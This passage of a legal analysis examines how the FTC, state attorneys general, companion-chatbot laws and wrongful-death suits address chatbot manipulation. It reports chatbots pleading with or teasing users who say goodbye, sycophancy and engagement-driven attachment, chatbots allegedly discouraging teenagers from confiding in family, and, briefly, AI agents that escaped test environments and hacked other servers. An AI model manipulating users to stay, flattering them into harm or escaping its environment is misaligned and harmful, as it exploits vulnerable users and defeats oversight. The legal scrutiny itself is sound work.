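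The FTC is used to dealing with financial losses such as a renewed subscription, but showing that the pleas cause renewals is difficult. Based on the results on intent to quit, pleading may even drive subscribers away, though the teaser might keep them. A company that has tested different replies on its users could know how each affects renewals, and the FTC can demand those test results.

According to a passage of the 1980 statement that Sayyed quotes, "emotional impact and other more subjective types of harm" do not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A footnote allows for extreme cases with clear tangible injury, and cites the law against debt collectors who harass people with late-night phone calls. A companion chatbot that pleads with its user at midnight is similar but much milder, and the user can switch it off.

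That is also the company's best argument on avoidability. Courts ask whether consumers had reason to anticipate the harm and the means to avoid it. The woman could close the app with one tap. She might not have expected the plea the first time she said goodbye, but she would by the tenth.

The FTC's best reply is that the test in the 1980 statement is whether the seller created or exploited an obstacle to free decision-making, so an available exit is not always a real one. One of the statement's examples is undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as seriously ill people offered fake cancer cures. Simulations by Williams, Carroll and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to plead mainly with the users least able to refuse. If a company's records showed that its model did this, the argument that those users could have left would be much weaker. Sayyed makes the related point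 that being able to switch to a competitor is not enough if the practice is undisclosed and difficult to detect. Users can easily see the plea, but they can't tell whether the model learned to use it on people like them.

Weighing the benefits against the harm should favour the FTC. Companions can make people less lonely, but the agency would weigh the benefits of the plea, not of the whole product, and users seem to gain little from the plea. The company might argue that training it away would make the companion colder, but Flourish works without it.

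An unfairness case over a single plea to one adult would therefore probably fail to show that the injury was substantial or that the adult could not reasonably have avoided it. A case based on millions of pleas would have a reasonable chance if internal evidence showed that they raised revenue or singled out vulnerable users.

In the long-conversation case, serious self-harm is plainly a substantial injury, and the statute also covers practices that are only likely to cause one. The user could have closed the app too, but the conversations were wearing down his judgement, and research on flattery by Cheng and colleagues suggests that people can shift their views without noticing why. The practice could also be deceptive. If a company advertises safeguards that it knows weaken in long conversations, failing to disclose this could be a material omission. OpenAI has publicly acknowledged such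 weakening, which would help it against a claim of concealment but make it harder to deny that it knew of the risk.

### What the dark-pattern cases established

The FTC has won its largest sums for manipulative design in cases about buttons and menus. The table shows the two main cases, one against Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, and the other against Amazon over its Prime subscription.

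| Case | Conduct the FTC alleged | Legal theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Games | A confusing button layout charged players who were only waking the game from sleep mode or previewing an item. Epic locked the accounts of people who disputed charges. | Unfairness | Settlement in December 2022, with $245 million for refunds |
| Amazon Prime | Checkout pages enrolled shoppers without their clear consent. Cancelling took four pages and six clicks, with fifteen options along the way. | Unfairness, and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act | Settlement in September 2025, with a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion for refunds |

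These cases showed that the layout of a screen can break the law even if every word on it is true, but neither produced a final judgment on dark patterns. Epic settled without a trial, and Amazon settled a few days into its trial, after the judge had ruled that it broke the Shoppers' Confidence Act by taking billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. The act requires online sellers of automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the terms, obtain informed consent and offer a simple way to cancel.

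Amazon's penalty also depended on the act, because Section 5 carries no fine for a first offence. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the FTC's usual shortcut for obtaining refunds in court. If the FTC won a case over chatbot goodbyes on Section 5 alone, the most likely result would be an order to stop, with fines only if the company disobeyed.

A chatbot's plea to stay has much in common with these designs. The order against Amazon forbids a button that reads "No, I don't want Free Shipping". That wording makes refusing feel foolish, much as "I'll be hurt" makes leaving feel unkind. Amazon's cancellation pages and the companion's plea both appear after a customer has decided to leave. In both cases, the company can measure across millions of users which obstacle best keeps them from leaving.

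The analogy fails because Epic and Amazon allegedly charged people who had not agreed to pay, a very clear consumer injury, while the chatbot's plea to stay takes only the user's time. The Fortnite player also did not know that the button would cost her anything, whereas a subscriber who reads "please don't leave" knows how to leave.

Manipulation by a chatbot is also harder to prove. Every shopper who saw a given Amazon page saw the same page, so the FTC could put a screenshot in its complaint. A chatbot generates each reply anew, and even PolyBuzz, the worst app in the farewell audit, answered 41% of goodbyes without manipulation. The agency would need a large sample of conversations and some way to connect the pattern to a decision the company made. It would also face a free-speech defence, which applies much more naturally to a sentence than to a payment button.

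The analogy works best when a user tries to cancel. If a customer had to get past pleas like the one from Nomi's character to stop her payments, the FTC could argue that the company failed to provide a simple way to cancel. If the argument succeeded, the company could face penalties under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. A company can avoid the problem by putting a plain cancel button where the chatbot can't interfere.

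A second FTC case against Epic comes closer to emotional harm. The FTC alleged that Fortnite had voice and text chat on by default, and that this was unfair because it exposed children and teenagers to bullying and harassment. The allegation shows that the agency is willing to treat psychological harm as an injury, at least for minors. Epic settled and paid a $275 million penalty under the federal children's privacy law, so no court decided whether the FTC was right.

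### The FTC's record on chatbots

The FTC has so far used Section 5 against AI companies mostly for overstating what their products could do. For example, DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer", and Workado exaggerated the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text. The agency has not publicly brought a comparable case over a chatbot that pleaded with or flattered its users.

In January 2025, three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed a complaint against Replika with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), alleging that the company used deceptive marketing and encouraged emotional dependence. Among other things, they objected to intimate messages early in a relationship and offers of paid upgrades at emotionally charged moments. Anyone can file such a complaint, and the FTC doesn't have to respond. There is no public sign that it has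 acted on this one, though its investigations are usually confidential.

In September 2025 the FTC sent information orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, its owner Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Replika's maker, Luka, was not among them. The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The study focuses on children and teenagers, and the companies' answers could contain the evidence that an unfairness case would need. But these studies are slow; an earlier one on social media and video streaming began in December 2020 and produced its report in September 2024. The chatbot study appears to be still under way, with no published findings or charges.

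On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since the summer over potential risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). In October it issued subpoenas, which are binding demands for evidence but not accusations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The reports connect the investigation with safety incidents, including AI agents that escaped their test environments and carried out cyberattacks, and not specifically with emotional manipulation. The FTC has announced no charges.

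### The proposed statement on steering

The FTC's newest theory of deception might apply directly to how a chatbot is trained, although the agency designed it for another purpose. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The agency responded on 1 July 2026 with a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which both sitting commissioners voted to publish for comment.

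In its proposed policy statement on AI accuracy, the FTC reasons that AI companies tell the public, explicitly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best answers they can, so consumers don't expect a system to pursue some other goal. Under the draft, a company that steers its system towards such a goal without telling consumers is likely to be deceiving them. The draft does not treat hallucinations as steering, because they result from technical limits, and a company can avoid liability with a prominent disclosure, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), a summary from the law firm Covington.

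The FTC's examples are political and concern developers who alter answers to correct "historical injustices" or to comply with Colorado's AI law, which the FTC also argues is overridden by federal law. But parts of its reasoning would also fit a model tuned for engagement. Covington summarizes the forbidden objectives as "ideological or other", and the FTC says motives are irrelevant, "whether motivated by profit, shaping public opinion, or anything else". A person who asks a general-purpose chatbot whether he was right in a quarrel probably doesn't expect the answer to be shaped to make him return.

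The theory would be weaker in the goodbye case. The FTC accepts that users expect chatbots to balance accuracy with other aims, and that someone may want entertainment more than truth. Zweifel-Keegan quotes the passage in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy association IAPP. A companion company could argue that its subscribers pay for a devoted character and get one. The FTC would then have to show that subscribers don't expect the character's devotion to be tuned to keep them in the app.

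The theory is also difficult to apply to unintended behavior. The law firm Steptoe, in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, describes it as a theory about intentional steering. OpenAI says nobody intended the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update. The draft distinguishes deliberate distortions from hallucinations caused by technical limits, but the sycophancy was neither, so the distinction doesn't settle how to treat it.

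The main objection to the draft is that it would let the government police editorial choices. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that every model is steered, because a developer has to decide how a raw model should behave before the model is useful. They compare the policy to forcing newspapers either to change their editing or to print a warning about their ideology. In Fentonmiller's words, "What the FTC calls 'steering' is what the Supreme Court calls editing." Critics also point out that in 2004 the FTC refused to act against Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" because it would have had to judge the news itself.

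This objection has much less force against engagement tuning. A company's records are enough to show whether it trained its model to increase time in the app, whereas the government would need its own view of history to judge whether an answer about history is ideologically distorted. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), who are among the draft's firmest opponents, concede in *Comments of TechFreedom* that product advice shaped by a hidden financial interest can be deceptive. Applying this to consolation or flattery would take a further step. A companion chatbot that begs a subscriber not to cancel is closer to their example, because the company has an obvious financial interest in her decision.

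Sayyed objects that the draft selectively condemns undisclosed "equity" goals while exempting undisclosed safety refusals, although both steer users away from what they asked for. Under his neutral rule, a hidden objective of any kind would be deceptive only if evidence showed that consumers specifically expected otherwise and that the difference was material. The FTC would then have to prove much more. But engagement tuning would be a natural test case, since the agency could survey what users expect and compare their answers with the reward signal.

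Companies could easily meet a disclosure requirement without making their chatbots less manipulative. The three advocacy groups suggest that the law might require developers to publish their system prompts, and cite a study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency of this kind. Publishing prompts would reveal an instruction to act needy, but not a reward signal, which need not appear in any prompt. A company that announced "we train our companions to keep you chatting" might also satisfy deception law even if its chatbots' pleas still worked, since people can feel guilty about leaving even when they know why the chatbot is asking them to stay.

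The FTC took comments until 31 July 2026, and the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August. When the agency published the draft, it did not say whether or when a final version would follow, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). A final version would not bind anyone by itself. The FTC would still have to bring a case against a particular company and persuade a court. Because of a 2024 Supreme Court decision, the court would interpret Section 5 without deferring to the agency's view.

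## State attorneys general and state chatbot laws

States can act without the FTC. Each state has its own law against deceptive or unfair business practices, usually worded much like Section 5, and its attorney general can enforce it in state court. In 2026 at least eleven states sued OpenAI or Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, over what their chatbots tell users.

### How state law differs from federal law

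The most important difference is that most state laws carry fines for a first offence, while Section 5 does not. Kentucky is seeking $2,000 per wilful violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

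It is often unclear what counts as one violation. If a Florida court counted every plea to stay as a separate violation, 10,000 pleas could cost a company $100 million, although the users' lost time would be worth about $700 at the rate used earlier. A court could also count users, days or adverts, which would give very different totals, and this uncertainty gives companies a reason to settle.

Like the FTC, an attorney general can sue without an injured customer. When TikTok challenged Kentucky's right to sue it, a judge held that alleged harm to consumers across the state was enough. Most states let consumers sue as well, but usually only over lost money or property, not harms such as lost sleep.

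States also define unfairness differently. Courts in some states, including Connecticut, still use an older FTC test based on whether a practice is immoral, oppressive or unscrupulous. Under that test, a judge could find it oppressive for a chatbot to exploit a lonely user's guilt without having to put a dollar value on the time she lost, which would be difficult in a federal case.

### Kentucky's case against Character.AI

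On 8 January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, became the first to sue Character.AI on behalf of a state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026). He also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the De Freitas who studied chatbots' replies to goodbyes).

The marketing claim is that the company presented Character.AI as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content and encouraging self-harm. The design claims concern easy sign-up, weak age checks and filters, and chatbots that imitate people or characters from children's programmes such as *Paw Patrol*. The complaint alleges that the product puts engagement ahead of children's wellbeing and encourages "isolation, and psychological manipulation". It also makes privacy claims over children's data. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky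 AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot* notes that Coleman seeks only an injunction for the claim under Kentucky's new privacy law.

Some characters allegedly called themselves psychologists or doctors. Pennsylvania sued over such claims in May 2026, citing a character named Emilie who claimed to be a "Doctor of Psychiatry". These claims make a much easier deception case than statements like "I'll be hurt if you leave", because a state can check whether a medical licence exists.

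Coleman first filed the complaint with many details blacked out, then filed an unredacted version in October. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes a chatbot that called a user "ugly as hell" and another that encouraged someone who was thinking of self-harm. How these chats came about is unclear. The complaint also cites a March 2025 email in which a user told the company's help centre that a chatbot had become aggressive and urged the user to jump off a bridge. The email may be more useful evidence than the chats because it could show that the company knew about such behaviour.

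These examples support the claim about weak filters better than the claim about engagement, because a company that wanted to keep users talking would be unlikely to train its chatbot to insult them. Kentucky would have a stronger case for manipulation with evidence of overly affectionate chatbots and documents showing that the company measured how long the affection kept children in the app.

Character.AI says it puts users' safety first, and it has restricted minors' access to some features. Google, which licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders in 2024, says it had no part in developing the products.

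The company's bankruptcy has since complicated the case. On 14 October, 40 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to protect users in any sale of the business, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They warned that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary restrictions on minors, and that the company holds users' private conversations about mental health and relationships. Those conversations would also show a new owner which users are lonely and what they respond to.

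Bankruptcy normally freezes lawsuits against a company, but governments enforcing laws such as these are exempt. So Kentucky can probably still seek an order to change the product, though it would have to join the other creditors to collect any penalties. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the allegations as of December 2026.

### Addictive design as an unfair practice

Kentucky has already persuaded one judge that addictive design can be an unfair practice. In October 2024 it sued TikTok, alleging that five features lead young people to use the app compulsively: its recommendation algorithm, endless scrolling, autoplay, likes and comments, and push notifications. TikTok filed a motion to dismiss, which asks the court to end the case before hearing evidence because the alleged facts, even if true, would break no law.

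In February 2026, a Kentucky judge refused to dismiss the state's case against TikTok (Scott Circuit Court, *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). Kentucky alleged that TikTok had deliberately designed its platform to exploit "developmental vulnerabilities in young users" and had caused substantial injury. The judge held that this, if true, would be an unfair practice. She treated deception as a separate claim, based on TikTok executives' public statements about screen-time tools and moderation. A state can therefore challenge a design even if the company advertised it honestly.

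The judge found that Kentucky had alleged substantial injury, a lack of countervailing benefits and an impact on consumers. She did not discuss whether users could reasonably have avoided the injury. In a federal case about a chatbot's goodbyes, one of the hardest things to prove would be that users could not reasonably have avoided the injury, so the case would be considerably easier to prove in a state court that left out this requirement.

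The order carries limited weight, however. It is a trial court's decision at the earliest stage of litigation, it does not bind the court hearing the Character.AI case, and it covers unfairness in one short paragraph. Kentucky's statute defines "unfair" as "unconscionable", which sounds like a higher standard, and the order doesn't explain how addictive design meets it. The reasoning also relies on children's vulnerability, so it may not help an adult subscriber.

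Applying it to chatbots raises another difficulty. Endless scrolling works the same way whatever the videos show, and Kentucky told the court that its case did not depend on the content of any video. A companion chatbot's plea for the user to stay is itself content, so the free-speech defence is stronger. A state could try to avoid that defence by challenging the choice of reward signal used to train the chatbot instead of the plea itself.

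### Florida's case against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The suit's ten counts include violations of the state's consumer law, negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Another count, for fraudulent misrepresentation, is against OpenAI but not Altman.

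The marketing allegations in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) mostly concern safety and accuracy. OpenAI assured parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, promoted it for managing healthcare, and showed it in adverts helping to run a 2,000-acre farm. Altman promised "a team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida says the adverts failed to disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes. This could be a good deception claim, but it has little to do with emotional manipulation.

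Florida's allegations about manipulation concern ChatGPT's design. The state says that ChatGPT's memory, on by default, let the chatbot simulate a personal connection and drew users "further and further into engagement". It describes sycophancy as a design feature and alleges that OpenAI built ChatGPT to act like a friend so that teenagers would use it more. The state also objects that the free version does not verify users' ages and that parental controls work only if a family chooses to link its accounts.

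The evidence for these claims is uneven. Florida cites the four-week trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues, which can't show whether heavy use made people lonely. The state also cites a survey in which 23% of teenagers who used AI chatbots said they had felt manipulated or pressured. But the survey covered chatbots in general, and teenagers' reports of feeling pressured don't establish how OpenAI trained its model. Internal documents about the model's reward signals would be more persuasive than the trial or the survey.

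Besides penalties, Florida seeks damages, the surrender of profits and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT, including a bar on collecting children's data without parental consent. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, although the complaint expressly disclaims any federal claim. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

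Later that month, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The request also relies on incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked other organisations' servers. Such a broad order would be hard to justify by sycophancy alone. No ruling on the request appears to be public.

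### Eight more suits and a settlement

On 14 October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI under their consumer laws: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. According to WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), Iowa alleges that ChatGPT pretends to be compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents or friends.

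OpenAI answered that ChatGPT already has protections for teenagers, reminds people to take breaks and is meant for users aged 13 and over. It said that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. Those figures are reassuring about the typical teenager, but even with an average that low, a few could be spending hours a day confiding in ChatGPT.

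In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, ending a trial over teenage social media addiction. It also agreed to stronger safety measures for children on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement doesn't resolve any legal questions about chatbots, but it suggests how much OpenAI might have to pay if it lost a case or settled to avoid losing.

### Laws written for companion chatbots

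A state that relies on its general consumer law has to persuade a judge that a term like "unfair" covers a new practice. Legislatures can avoid this by passing laws that name the practice. Sixteen states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature.

The table compares Washington State's HB 2225, probably the strongest of the 2026 laws on manipulation, with the two 2025 laws that started the trend.

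| | California SB 243 | New York's companion law | Washington HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | November 2025 | January 2027 |
| What counts as a companion | A human-like system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations | A system that simulates a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and discussing personal matters | A system that can sustain a human-like relationship over many conversations |
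| Ban on manipulative engagement | No | No | Yes, but only for minors |
| Telling users it is an AI | If a reasonable person might think it was human; always for known minors, with a reminder every three hours to take a break | At the start and every three hours | At the start and every three hours; every hour for minors |
| Self-harm | A protocol to prevent harmful content and refer users to crisis services | A protocol to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services | A protocol to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services |
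| Who enforces it | Injured users, who can claim their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | The attorney general and injured users, under the state's consumer law |

An early, broader version of California's SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that requirement. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after legislators made changes the industry had asked for, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games.

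According to JCOTS, states including Connecticut (SB 5) modelled their proposals on California's. Most of these proposals require regular disclosures and a crisis protocol, limit manipulative features for minors, and leave enforcement to the attorney general.

### What these laws would do about the goodbye

California's law would not help the woman in the goodbye case. She knows her companion is software, so its operator doesn't even have to tell her that it is. In New York, the app would have to remind her that it was not human when she started chatting and again every three hours, but it could still say it would be hurt if she left.

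Starting in January, Washington's law will require chatbot operators to prevent certain manipulative techniques, but only when they know that the user is a minor or when they aim the chatbot at minors. These techniques include simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation, use the app less or delete an account. They also include excessive praise meant to foster attachment.

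Even for minors, the list might not cover the teaser "I want to say one more thing", because it doesn't simulate distress. A company could comply by replacing its guilt trips with teasers, which kept people chatting longer in experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. An enforcer could reply that the list contains only examples, but would then have to show that the teaser prolonged an emotional relationship.

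Critics of disclosure usually say that telling people "this is an AI" does little, and here they seem to be right. Participants in those experiments knew they were talking to a chatbot and stayed longer anyway, so a reminder would hardly have helped them leave.

Disclosure is more useful to people who are confused about what they are talking to. Florida's complaint cites an experiment in which participants judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than they judged the actual human to be. A child talking to a character that says it is a therapist might also benefit from a reminder that it is an AI. But most adults who subscribe to a companion app chose it because it is an AI companion.

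JCOTS proposes a more direct rule, a "friction-free exit" for every user, which would ban manipulative features that make leaving a chat or deleting an account harder than staying. The ban would cover the plea and probably the teaser, and a regulator could test compliance by sending an app a few hundred goodbye messages, as De Freitas and colleagues did. JCOTS would also require companies to offer a less sycophantic model by default, which is harder to enforce because there is no agreed limit on flattery.

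In the long-conversation case, the self-harm duties matter more. California's definition probably covers a general-purpose chatbot that a man confides in for months, while New York's may not if the chatbot never asks him emotional questions unprompted. JCOTS thinks the distinction between companions and other chatbots makes little policy sense, because people use both for companionship and the risks come from the same technology. Even where the duties apply, an operator could show the man a crisis line whenever he mentions suicide while the chatbot keeps discouraging him from telling his family. Whether that would satisfy the law depends on how courts read phrases such as "reasonable efforts".

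JCOTS doubts that states have the means to settle such questions. Attorneys general are short of staff, and there is no technical agency to audit chatbots or explain what the vague terms require.

### Federal bills and attempts to override state law

Federal pressure is one reason so many states protect only minors. President Trump's order of December 2025, which also led to the FTC's draft statement on steering, discourages "onerous" state AI laws but makes an exception for "child safety protections". According to JCOTS, several states focused on minors because of that exception. The exception limits which state laws the administration may ask Congress to override, but it does not expressly stop the Justice Department from challenging a child-safety law in court.

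An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The administration needs either a court ruling that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, or a new statute from Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

Congress would also find it difficult to stop the attorneys general by banning state AI laws. Troutman Pepper Locke notes that Kentucky is suing under laws that do not specifically mention AI. A federal statute that overrode SB 243 might not block such suits unless Congress also exempted AI companies from ordinary consumer law, which would be much harder to defend politically.

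The best-known federal proposal is the GUARD Act, a Senate bill that would ban minors from using AI companions and require companies to verify the age of everyone who uses one. Chatbots would have to disclose regularly that they are not human, and companies could not release one that encourages minors to harm themselves. Adults would face an age check and see more reminders, but the bill would not stop a chatbot from pleading with them to stay when they try to end a conversation.

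As of August 2026, Congress had not passed any law on chatbots, and JCOTS still listed the GUARD Act as introduced. The House had passed the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to give minors crisis resources and a break reminder after three hours. The SAFE BOTs Act would require a similar reminder but ban states from passing laws on the same matters. If a court decided that the ban covered Washington's law, teenagers there could lose their protection from chatbots that guilt-trip them when they try to leave, and get a break reminder instead.

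## The chatbot lawsuits and where they stand

Washington's ban on chatbots that guilt-trip users will protect only minors, but an injured adult can still sue under ordinary injury law. By mid-November 2025, families and users had filed at least eight suits over ChatGPT in California, six of them concerning adults. No jury has yet decided a case of this kind, so the complaints' accounts are still allegations. This is true even where they quote chat logs, because the plaintiffs' lawyers chose which passages to quote.

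### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to companion chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, in what her lawyers call the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company. She alleged that the company designed and marketed predatory chatbots to minors. Her son had grown attached to a chatbot that played the *Game of Thrones* character Daenerys Targaryen and allegedly talked to him in romantic and sexual terms.

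Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The founders had worked on chatbots at Google before leaving to start Character Technologies. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) lists her claims as product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment, intentional infliction of emotional distress, and violations of Florida's consumer law.

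In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the suit proceed. The wrongful-death and consumer claims survived, and Google also had to face most of the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Conway also allowed product claims and declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she made no findings of fact.

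Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which covers outrageous conduct that deliberately or recklessly causes severe distress. Judging by its name, this claim is the closest to emotional manipulation, but none of the first eight suits against OpenAI includes it. Their lawyers rely mainly on defective design, failure to warn and negligence, which do not require proof that anyone wanted to upset the user.

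In January 2026, news broke that the defendants were settling Garcia's case and several others, including *Montoya v. Character Technologies*, which also concerned a minor's suicide. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) lists the founders, Google and Alphabet among those likely to settle. The plaintiffs' law firm joined Character.AI in a statement praising the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on safety for teenagers. The settlement terms do not appear to be public.

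No appeals court ruled on Conway's decision before the settlement. Other judges can cite it but don't have to follow it. Character Technologies' bankruptcy froze suits against the company, but the freeze does not automatically protect other defendants, so a family that sues over Character.AI now has a strong reason to include Google.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT began as a homework helper and over several months took on "the role of confidant and therapist" (complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). They also allege that it discouraged Adam from confiding in his family and gave him information about ways to end his life.

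The Raines allege that OpenAI could have stopped those conversations. They say its systems could already identify dangerous exchanges and that the company used the same kind of technology to block requests for copyrighted material. The comparison is effective, but refusing to print song lyrics does the user little harm, whereas abruptly cutting off someone in despair could leave him with nobody to talk to. The Raines would do better to argue that OpenAI could have passed such conversations to a human reviewer, which they also allege.

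The family also alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o ahead of Google in May 2024. According to Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, the family's lawyers promised to prove that the company rushed the chatbot to market for billions of dollars. Internal records confirming the rushed testing would do more to prove negligence than manipulation, because hurried testing can explain why a company missed a dangerous behavior in its model but not what caused it.

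The Raines allege that OpenAI designed its chatbot to foster attachment, choosing features such as lasting memory, human-sounding empathy and constant validation because they kept people engaged.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and points to problems he had before he used it. Kang's (2025) *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* reports that the company also argues that his own misuse of the platform caused his actions. OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused many of his queries about self-harm and directed him to crisis lines or trusted people more than 100 times. Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case* adds that OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal and invoked Section 230, which shields online services from liability for what others post.

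The more than 100 referrals could help either side. They suggest that the safeguards often worked and that the passages in the complaint give a one-sided picture. But they also mean that the software detected the danger each time and, if the complaint is right, continued the relationship anyway. The full transcripts should show what ChatGPT wrote after each referral, which matters more than the number of referrals.

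### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

By early 2026 similar suits were pending in four California counties. On 3 February the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought twelve of them together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, also known as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431. One judge handles the shared disputes before trial, such as which documents OpenAI must hand over. The proceeding is not a class action, so each plaintiff keeps a separate claim and has to prove what ChatGPT did to a particular person.

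Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports thirteen suits. The extra one may be Taylor Rose Knowlton's, which Judge Stephen Murphy left out because he had no confirmation that the lawyers had given proper notice of it.

The petition that led to the order describes the first eight cases. Five concern people who died by suicide: Adam Raine, Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking (26) and Joe Ceccanti (48). The plaintiffs in the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, say that ChatGPT drew them into delusions. Brooks says it assured him for weeks that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery.

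Plaintiffs filed seven of the eight suits on 6 November 2025. They allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", in the words of Fortune (2025). Such warnings would be important evidence, but so far they are only alleged.

All eight concern GPT-4o, and according to the petition, the harm occurred in April 2025 or later. The deaths don't match the timing of the sycophantic update OpenAI released that month. Adam Raine died on 11 April, almost two weeks before the update, and the other four died in the summer, long after OpenAI had reversed it. The plaintiffs will therefore have to show that GPT-4o was defective in its ordinary state. OpenAI's public admission about the update helps them only indirectly, as evidence that the company knew its training could produce such behaviour.

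The petition blames a combination of features, including memory, flattery, human-like mannerisms and an "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement". The insistence on engagement doesn't explain every case. When Shamblin indicated on the morning of his death that he was about to end his life, the chatbot allegedly replied with an affectionate farewell, which *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes. This is almost the reverse of the goodbye case, since a model trained purely to prolong conversations would be expected to keep him talking. Sycophancy is a better explanation, because the model went along with his stated plan.

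Four of the suits over deaths add a claim based on criminal law. California makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide, and under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can help prove negligence. Shamblin's parents also cite the law on manslaughter. The suicide law is difficult to apply because a court would have to find that OpenAI acted deliberately, and the company can respond that nobody there knew of the conversation or wrote the chatbot's reply.

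OpenAI supported the coordination. The Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in a murder-suicide case, opposed it. The Raines had filed months before anyone else and presumably had the most to lose by waiting. Murphy's order paused all twelve cases and barred further challenges to the complaints until a permanent judge took over.

That judge is now Ethan Schulman. At a hearing in July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No trial date or ruling on a demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss, appears to be public. Swift expects the litigation to last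 for years.

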